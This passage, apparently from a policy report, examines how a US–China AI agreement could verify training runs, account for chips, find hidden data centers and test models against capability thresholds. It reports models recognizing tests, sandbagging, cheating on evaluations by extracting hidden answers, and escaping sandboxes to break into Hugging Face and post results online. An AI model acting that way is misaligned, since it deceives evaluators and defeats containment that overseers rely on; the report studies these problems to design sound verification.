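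The segments to be checked must be chosen after the developer commits to its records, or the developer could prepare honest records for just those segments. The procedure in *SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from a source that doesn't exist until the developer has committed, such as the next block of a public blockchain. Two governments could instead each commit to a secret number, then reveal and combine the numbers.

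Storage is a practical difficulty. At 12 bytes per parameter, including the training algorithm's working records, 10,000 copies of a model with 200 billion parameters would fill 24 million gigabytes. Under *SciCheck*, inspectors draw segments after each pass through the data and the developer deletes the rest. The example run makes only one pass, so inspectors would need to draw more often to save space. Weekly draws would cut the storage to about a tenth, but inspectors who become suspicious later couldn't go back to a deleted segment.

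If 1 per cent of the segments are false, re-running 300 of the 10,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, by the sampling formula in the previous section. This takes 3 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand chips running at the speed assumed earlier would take three weeks. The compute needed rises quickly if the developer falsified fewer segments.

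| False segments | Share of the run | Re-runs for a 95% chance of catching one | Computing power (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 1% | About 300 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 0.1% | About 2,600 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

These figures assume that the inspectors choose at random, that they have the developer's code and suitable hardware, and that the last saved copy is the model the developer goes on to use. They also assume that a re-run matches an honest segment closely enough for a false one to stand out.

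Choi and colleagues found a test that needs less compute, so inspectors can apply it to every segment. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each saved copy should do unusually well on the text it has supposedly just seen. Testing 1 per cent of the text, together with their other new checks, takes 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. The test exposes invented copies and missing data. Inspectors enforcing a data limit also need to detect hidden additions, which this test cannot do because they don't have the added text.

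To detect added data, the researchers had to rely on other signs. In a GPT-2 training run with 18 segments, they increased the data in one segment by half, or added 5 per cent of computer code. The model's parameters moved suspiciously far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the difference. The researchers concede that these defenses would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

### Why honest re-runs differ

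Chips round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers together first, and then adding 1.00, gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Training adds a great many numbers in parallel, often in an order that varies from run to run.

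In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same settings and random seed gave matching errors for the first two steps but different errors from the third. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that differences between types of chip can also accumulate over a whole run.

Checking short segments limits how far two honest runs can drift apart. Inspectors can then allow for the remaining mismatch by comparing it with how much the model changed during the segment. Choi and colleagues use this measure:

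relative error = distance between the re-run and the saved copy ÷ average distance each moved from the starting copy

"Distance" here means how far apart two sets of parameters are. The inspecting body would have to choose the largest distance it accepts. A strict limit would lead to accusations against honest developers, while a loose one would leave room for small additions.

Exact repetition would remove the need for this compromise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip when training an image model and fine-tuning GPT-2. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues applied exact repetition to the whole pre-training of a language model.

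### How far the method has come

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about a month. Their software fixes the order of every sum and makes every supported machine round the same way. They published the data and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer and check that every bit of the result matches.

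Their training ran at about a fifth of the speed of conventional software on the same machines. At that rate, the example run would take almost a year instead of 70 days, or need 50,000 chips instead of 10,000. They used low-precision arithmetic to avoid an even larger slowdown, and the model's error gradually diverged from that of a conventionally trained version, with a final gap equivalent to about 22 per cent in perplexity. They expect to reduce the slowdown further, since part of it comes from how they compute the hashes, but few frontier developers would accept anything close to a fivefold slowdown. The two governments would also have to examine the software, which is Gensyn's property.

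Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, greatly reduced the computation needed for checking. While the model trains, their software records a fingerprint of the data and parameters at every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates on the developer's own machines. An outsider can check the resulting certificate without repeating any training. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. When text was added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, the software detected the change almost every time.

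They spread the false text evenly through training, which makes random checks more effective. They also assume that the developer cannot forge the behavior of the program that signs the certificate. That may be reasonable for their intended use, researchers submitting results to a public leaderboard, but it is much less plausible when a national intelligence agency is helping the developer.

All this work is still far from frontier scale. By the formula used earlier, pre-training OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the compute in two of the example run's 10,000 segments. Larger runs use more chips, fail more often and rely on more complicated software, any of which could make exact repetition harder.

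Reinforcement learning is a more basic gap. Choi and colleagues say their procedure doesn't apply to it, because the model writes the data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data beforehand. A developer could instead commit to the training environments and scoring programs, and hash the model's attempts as it produces them. Inspectors would then load a saved copy of the model, have it repeat some of the tasks, score the attempts and recalculate the update. This would work only if text generation were repeatable too. Until someone demonstrates it on a large run, inspectors will be less able to check reinforcement learning than any other kind of training, though it probably matters most for skill in cyberattacks and AI research.

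### Where to run the checks

Whoever repeats the segments needs the developer's data, code and parameters. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the inspectors with them. An American company would not hand them to Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese company is just as unlikely to hand them to American inspectors.

One solution is a data center that both governments trust. Each would inspect the building and the machines until it was confident nothing could leak. The developer would bring in encrypted data and saved copies. The machines would then repeat the segments and run the agreed classifier on the text, and only the verdict would leave. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", but the center could be small. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the thousand chips in the example would cost about $31 million, excluding the building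 and its security.

Secure hardware could make some of these checks at the training site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes security features built into chips that could log what each chip does, and devices that inspectors could attach to existing machines to record the data passing between chips or measure power use. Some built-in features are already common because companies want them for ordinary cybersecurity. Built-in features would reveal the most, but both countries would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and older chips without good security might need replacing.

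A government that owns a chip can also take it apart. Shavit accepts that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that inspectors would see. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor whose enclosure would destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof enclosures and devices for recording chip traffic among the things still to be designed or found.

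A cryptographic proof requires neither shared buildings nor special chips. The developer's computers produce a mathematical proof that they carried out the declared calculation, and anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, the most private kind, without seeing the data. But producing these proofs is slow. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite one that needs a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The example model is 20,000 times as large. If the time grew only in proportion to size, a million updates would take about six centuries unless many machines shared the work. Some researchers are more hopeful. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled their June 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

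| Approach | Maturity | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-runs in a jointly trusted data center | Re-runs tested on small models; center still to be built | 3% of the run in the example, plus about $31 million in chips | Both governments must trust the site |
| Security features inside chips | Some already in use, but not proven against states | Replacing insecure chips | Both governments must trust the suppliers |
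| Secure devices added to chips | Prototype perhaps two years from the start of work | Fitting and guarding every covered machine | The owner has physical access |
| Cryptographic proofs | Small models | Enormous extra computing with current methods | Speed |

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose combining special hardware in data centers with a jointly verified center for confidential checks. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and sensitive military uses of AI, so the forecast is less optimistic than it may sound. But it depends on governments starting the work, and AI could advance a great deal in five years if capabilities keep doubling every few months.

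### Most of the data, or all of it

Baker and colleagues warn that, even with mature tools, inspectors might be able to check a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data but not one covering all of it. The 90 per cent figure illustrates their report's scope, and nobody has measured the point at which verification fails. They designed their methods for computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, and random samples and imprecise sensors can miss anything much smaller.

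In the example run, reinforcement learning takes about 6 per cent of the total computing power, so a check that covered only 90 per cent could miss the entire stage, along with everything the model practiced in it.

Much less restricted text may be enough to restore knowledge that a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues suggested a figure of 0.055 per cent of the original data for a much smaller model. At that proportion, the developer would need 11 billion tokens of restricted text, which would fill fewer than six segments. Even if this text filled six segments, re-running 300 at random would have only about a 17 per cent chance of catching one. Inspectors would have to repeat 39 per cent of the run to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

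Unusually large changes in the parameters might point inspectors to those segments, and repeating a segment exactly would expose even a slight addition to it. Neither check would help if the developer waited until the declared run was over and then trained a copy of the finished model further, because the committed data and all the saved copies would be genuine.

Caps on large categories are easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a developer applied the agreed classifier to nearly all of its pre-training data, or that practice in AI research used less than a tenth of total computing. If a developer secretly replaced 100 billion tokens, filling 50 segments, re-running 300 segments would have a 78 per cent chance of catching it, and re-running 600 would raise that to 95 per cent. A ban on methods for making pathogens more dangerous would also need other evidence, such as tests of the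 finished model and reports from staff.

Inspectors could also try to control the finished model so that nobody can retrain it on an unmonitored machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that built-in chip security or monitoring of chip traffic might confirm that a model stays contained. For instance, the model's parameters could be encrypted so that only chips with the right security features can decrypt them. This would not work for models whose developers publish the parameters.

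### Accounting for known chips

A data center that reports one training run may carry out others. Over a year, the example's ten thousand chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to pre-train the model five times. Inspectors therefore also have to account for the chips' use during the rest of the year, much of which would go to serving customers. Under what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, the operator declares every large task, and inspectors check that the declared tasks add up to the work the chips did.

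Power meters and similar sensors can measure the total only approximately. An error of 1 per cent over the year would leave 1.3 × 10^24 operations unaccounted for, nearly a hundred times what it would take to retrain the example model on 0.055 per cent of its data. The accounts could therefore rule out a second frontier run, but not a short period of forbidden training.

Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler control for chips that only serve customers. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly within each group but give each group a very slow connection to the outside. The connection would carry answers to users but not the far larger volume of data needed to train across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The restriction should stop a large run, but one group of 128 chips could still do the same small amount of retraining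 in about three days.

Shavit proposes checking the chips themselves. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days on average. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which declared run had produced each fingerprint. He estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching training runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of completion. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

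He assumed a world stock of ten million chips. The latest count is 20.2 million, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470. Many older chips also lack the security features his plan requires. Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. To catch the small retraining run described above, inspectors would have to examine every H100 nearly six times a year.

### Looking for hidden facilities

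These checks apply only to chips inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would find other chips mainly by tracking them from the factory instead of searching the world for secret data centers. But records that start now don't cover chips companies have already sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many frontier AI chips are missing. Of the 20.2 million in total, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch doesn't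 try to include smaller sites.

Satellites can find some of the rest, because chips produce heat and the large cooling systems that remove it are visible from above. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with training times at the speed assumed for the example.

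| H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Known data centers above this power | Time to pre-train the example model | Time to retrain it on 0.055% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 | 70 days | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Nearly 2 years | 9 hours |
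| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 19 years | 4 days |

Electricity records also make it hard to tell a small data center from other sites. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the country under inspection can refuse them permission to fly.

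This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before other kinds of enforcement. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones are more robust because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. Their estimate that detection is reliable only for sites with at least 10,000 chips is based on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

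That limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Even 10,000 chips could pre-train the example model in 70 days. An agreement would therefore need to start with a thorough count of existing chips and let each country investigate gaps in the other's records.

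### Informants and scattered sites

Insiders may reveal violations that monitoring of buildings misses. Baker and colleagues point out that governments could start whistleblower programs and staff interviews without new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 98 per cent with 200 people, 64 per cent with 50, and only 10 per cent with five. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the real chance would probably be lower where informants face prison. Still, a secret frontier run is much more likely to be reported than a small retraining project, because more people know about it.

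The same reasoning applies to distributed training, in which many small groups of chips work on one model over the internet. Each group could stay below the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the operator to use five times as many sites.

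The operator would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any of those technicians might reveal the operation. The United States or China could also demand a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), and evidence found there might lead to the rest of the network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. However, the estimated number of sites comes from a simulation that extends published results to untested scales, and a more efficient way to train over slow connections could reduce that number.

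## Whether tests can show that a model is below a threshold

Inspectors could account for every document and chip and still not know what the finished model can do, so a capability threshold depends on tests of the model itself. A data limit would probably need such tests too, because a developer can retrain a finished model without changing any record of the declared training run.

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has the skill to do so. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also result from poor tools, too little time, a badly worded task or the model holding back on purpose.

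### What a failed test proves

Even with good tools and an honest model, luck limits what a failure proves. By the formula used earlier for random samples of documents, a model with a true success rate of 9.5 per cent would fail 30 independent attempts in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Testers who see no success in 30 attempts can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below about 10 per cent. After n failures, this upper limit is

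1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows what a success rate at that limit would mean for someone who can try 100 times.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a 1 per cent success rate may be dangerous. Ruling it out takes about 300 attempts, which require little time and compute for a short quiz but a great deal of both for a task that runs for days. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a faulty tool ruins the first of 30 attempts, it will probably ruin the other 29 as well, and they will add almost no evidence.

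Testing a model against a threshold based on a 50 per cent success rate requires many different tasks. In the earlier example, a developer had to stop training once a model succeeded on half of the research projects that take a skilled person 57 hours. With only 20 projects, a model whose true success rate is 50 per cent could easily score from 30 to 70 per cent. Testers would need about 150 projects to catch four out of five models with a true rate of 50 per cent while wrongly stopping only one in twenty with a true rate of 40 per cent. Having one skilled person complete each project would take 8,550 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Testers would also have to replace any project that leaked.

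Frequent testing also increases the number of false alarms. If a company runs 20 such tests in a year on models whose true success rate is 40 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 64 per cent. Requiring a second test to confirm the first would cut this to about 5 per cent, but it would also miss 36 per cent of models that had reached the trigger, instead of 20 per cent.

### How the setup changes the score

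A test score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the software that connects a model to them, called a harness, controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Testing with the second harness cost about 28 per cent less.

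Astra's score with the standard harness also depended heavily on the amount of reasoning. The model scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning, 17.5 per cent on the low setting and 62.7 per cent on the highest. A tester who tried only the first two settings might have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

OpenAI had found the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when the model, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves from the record. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had good reason to investigate because high scores help sell a model. Under a capability threshold,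 a low score would let the company continue training, so it would have much less reason to question the result.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table compares the results under METR's three ways of counting such attempts with the 57-hour trigger, treating software tasks as if they were the research projects in that example.

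| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Result under a 57-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Training continues |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Training stops |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests | Training stops |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR still concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment is reasonable, but a treaty would need a rule for when the main test produces no usable result.

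Some models cheat far more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every cheating attempt counted as a failure, a model that often cheated could score below a threshold even if it could do the tasks honestly.

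### What an agreement would have to fix in advance

Negotiators should settle these choices before anyone tests a model, because afterwards each government would know which choice favored its own companies. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Try the developer's best setup and the testers' best setup, and count the higher score |
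| Effort | Use every reasoning setting, with a fixed budget for each task |
| Repeated attempts | Make the same number of attempts with every model |
| Cheating | Count a break-in as a success in a cyber test; in other tests, repair the flaw and repeat the task |
| Version of the model | Test one that does not refuse dangerous requests |
| Extra training | Allow testers a fixed number of worked examples |
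| Uncertainty | Stop training if the upper end of the 95% interval passes the trigger |

Using the upper end of the interval would give companies a reason to help testers get a precise result. With METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol would still pass, since its interval ends at 40 hours. The drafters could also reduce the safety margin in the trigger, because the interval would already cover some of the possible error.

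Companies' own decisions are less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. One reason is that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's next system card doesn't make clear what score would have crossed this threshold. An overall judgment may be more accurate than a single score, but a rival government could not check it.

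A numerical criterion can also leave it unclear whether a model is below a threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is for a different internal model, but an inspector enforcing a limit of 2 could not tell from such an estimate whether the company had crossed it.

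### Models that recognize tests

Frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

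Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, which probably gives an upper limit on how often they notice unprompted. Models that reason in writing sometimes raise the possibility themselves. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of some tests. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

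A fall in this rate is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or mentioned them less often. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that helped to separate tests from real use in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because stated awareness was so common.

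Later system cards mostly show awareness of being tested increasing. Anthropic found that this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card barely estimates how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Argon*, also by thezvi, reports much higher awareness in Google's new model.

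It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse when they detect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models' output described the situation as a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases but only 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. One likely reason is that some misidentified the test's purpose. They respected warnings in 61 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified what the test measured, but in only 23 per cent when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions.

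Most of this evidence is about how models behave, but a capability threshold depends on what they can do. If a model recognizes a capability test, that is a problem only if it then holds back. Inspectors could check for this by grading a sample of the model's real work inside the company, where it is much less likely to suspect a test, although companies would be reluctant to show them that work.

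### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, could originate with the model or with its developer. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers both possibilities. Under a treaty, the developer may be the greater worry, because a company that trained its model to score below the threshold could continue training while its rivals stopped.

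*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team had up to 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different instructions and examine the models' internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging the three normal models.

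The investigators then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than guessing would get on average. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in the underperforming models, but it also improved some of the honest ones, so the investigators found it hard to tell them apart.

This result is useful for a treaty despite the team's poor detection record, because inspectors don't need to prove that anyone cheated if the rule counts each model's score after a short period of training. However, they would have to train the model on the same kind of task as the test, because examples from other kinds did not restore the hidden ability. The agreement would also have to limit this training, because one worked example mostly reveals an existing ability but hundreds of millions of tokens on a subject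 could create a new one.

Taylor and colleagues warn that their underperforming models may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms without researchers making it do so. They based both models on the same open model and used questions with clear right answers. Nobody has shown that the method works on a research project that takes a person 57 hours.

### Whether scores measure harm

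A model can do very well on a biology test without helping anyone make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomized trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. One senior author, Luca Righetti, proposed using this kind of evidence to set thresholds. In 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. Half of the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

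Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

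The trial is good evidence that models with high scores did not give beginners a large advantage, but it does not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Today's models are also stronger, and trained biologists may benefit from them much more than beginners do.

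Anthropic's exercises with experts give partial evidence about newer models. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. But no report from these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to save experts a lot of time on plans that would probably still fail.

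A laboratory trial is too slow for deciding whether a training run may continue. This one took eight weeks, as long as the testing interval in the earlier example, and the results came out six months later. Governments could instead run a trial every year or so to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can achieve. Otherwise they might enforce a limit on a score that has little to do with the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that proving a model scores below a limit does not show that the limit addresses the original concern.

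### Forecasts and tests during training

Outside testers are beginning to get access to models during training. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four can receive saved copies of models, training data and source code as their work requires. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they will not yet show how well outsiders can enforce a capability limit.

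Copies of a model saved during pre-training are hard to test fairly because they do not reliably follow instructions. Testers could first give each copy the same short course of post-training. This would take extra computing power, but it would make scores from different stages easier to compare.

Forecasts could help testers decide when to look more closely. Before a run, the developer would predict the scores of each saved copy, and any copy that did much better than predicted would get extra tests. METR has made similar forecasts about whole models. After testing GPT-5, it predicted that further small improvements were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research. METR later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, was a low-risk improvement in line with the trend, partly because the model's design and training incentives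 had not changed in risky ways.

Forecasts can be far too low or far too high. OpenAI's score with ARC Prize's standard harness rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra about two months later. In the biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27 per cent of people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. A good forecast therefore justifies testing a model less often, but not skipping the tests.

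### When testing itself does harm

To measure a dangerous ability, testers often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cyber test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails, when the models broke into Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the database they broke into held the answers to the test. In a separate incident, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub.

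OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stays within its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but Astra may have recognized the test. Infobae also reports that, in later audits, OpenAI found models trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data.

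A cyber threshold should be low enough for testers to contain any model that reaches it. Better containment can make a test less realistic, however. A model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack a real company, but it may notice that the websites and services around it are fake. For the most dangerous abilities, testers should probably accept less realism and allow a larger safety margin. Inspectors should travel to the model, because sending them a version without safeguards would create another copy that someone could steal.

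### Using tests to check a data limit

Tests can also help inspectors enforce a ban on certain training data. If a model that supposedly wasn't trained on virology papers does unusually well on virology questions, its developer may have broken the ban. Such a score would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a breach, because the model could also have learned the answers from permitted subjects or from restricted text that the classifier missed, or guessed them from clues in the questions.

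Suppose one in 20 developers breaks the ban, and the test flags 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of honest developers. A flag then raises the probability of a breach from 5 to about 30 per cent, by the formula used earlier for flagged text. That easily justifies an inspection, but most flagged developers would still be innocent. For an unflagged developer, the probability falls to about 1 per cent, provided the developer has not hidden the model's ability.

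Inspectors would first need to know how well a model trained without the restricted material should score. They could train pairs of small models, one with the material and one without, and project the difference in scores to larger sizes. The projection would be uncertain because nobody has published such a pair at frontier scale.

Testing saved copies would also help inspectors choose which training segments to re-run. In the earlier example, re-running 300 of the 10,000 segments at random had only a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six that contained banned text. If the virology score jumped between two weekly copies, inspectors could concentrate on the roughly 1,000 segments from that week. If all six came from that week, re-running 300 of its segments at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

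Tests can detect some retraining after the declared run. Inspectors could periodically test the version a company is using and look for a restricted skill that was missing before. They could not test a secret copy, however, so a low score for the official model would not prove that the developer had no other version.

### Who would write and guard the tests

A secret test loses its value once a developer has seen it, so neither government would trust tests written only by the other. Each country could write the tests for the other's models, but it would then have a reason to make them easy so that its rival reached the trigger early. To prevent this, the writers could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of 100 tests and let the other side inspect 50 at random for fairness. Testers would use the remaining 50. If ten of the 100 were unfair, the chance of the inspected half containing none of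 them would be less than one in a thousand. But each round would use up all 100 tests.

Inspectors also have to know which model they are testing. A company that provided access only over the internet could substitute a weaker one. Inspectors could instead compare the model's fingerprint with that of the last saved copy from the declared run, then test the model in a data center that both governments trust. They would have to guard the test answers from the model as well as from the company, because the models in the Hugging Face incident broke into a system that held the answers to their test.

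Some tests would be dangerous to share. Sheehan (2026) warns in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that working out how to test for a new capability can come close to working out how to build it. For example, a large set of AI research projects with reliable scoring would also make an excellent training environment. Test developers might therefore share their general methods and keep the tasks secret.

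The agreement would also have to protect the testers' independence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that nobody should treat the arrangement as formal oversight. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a better example to follow. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

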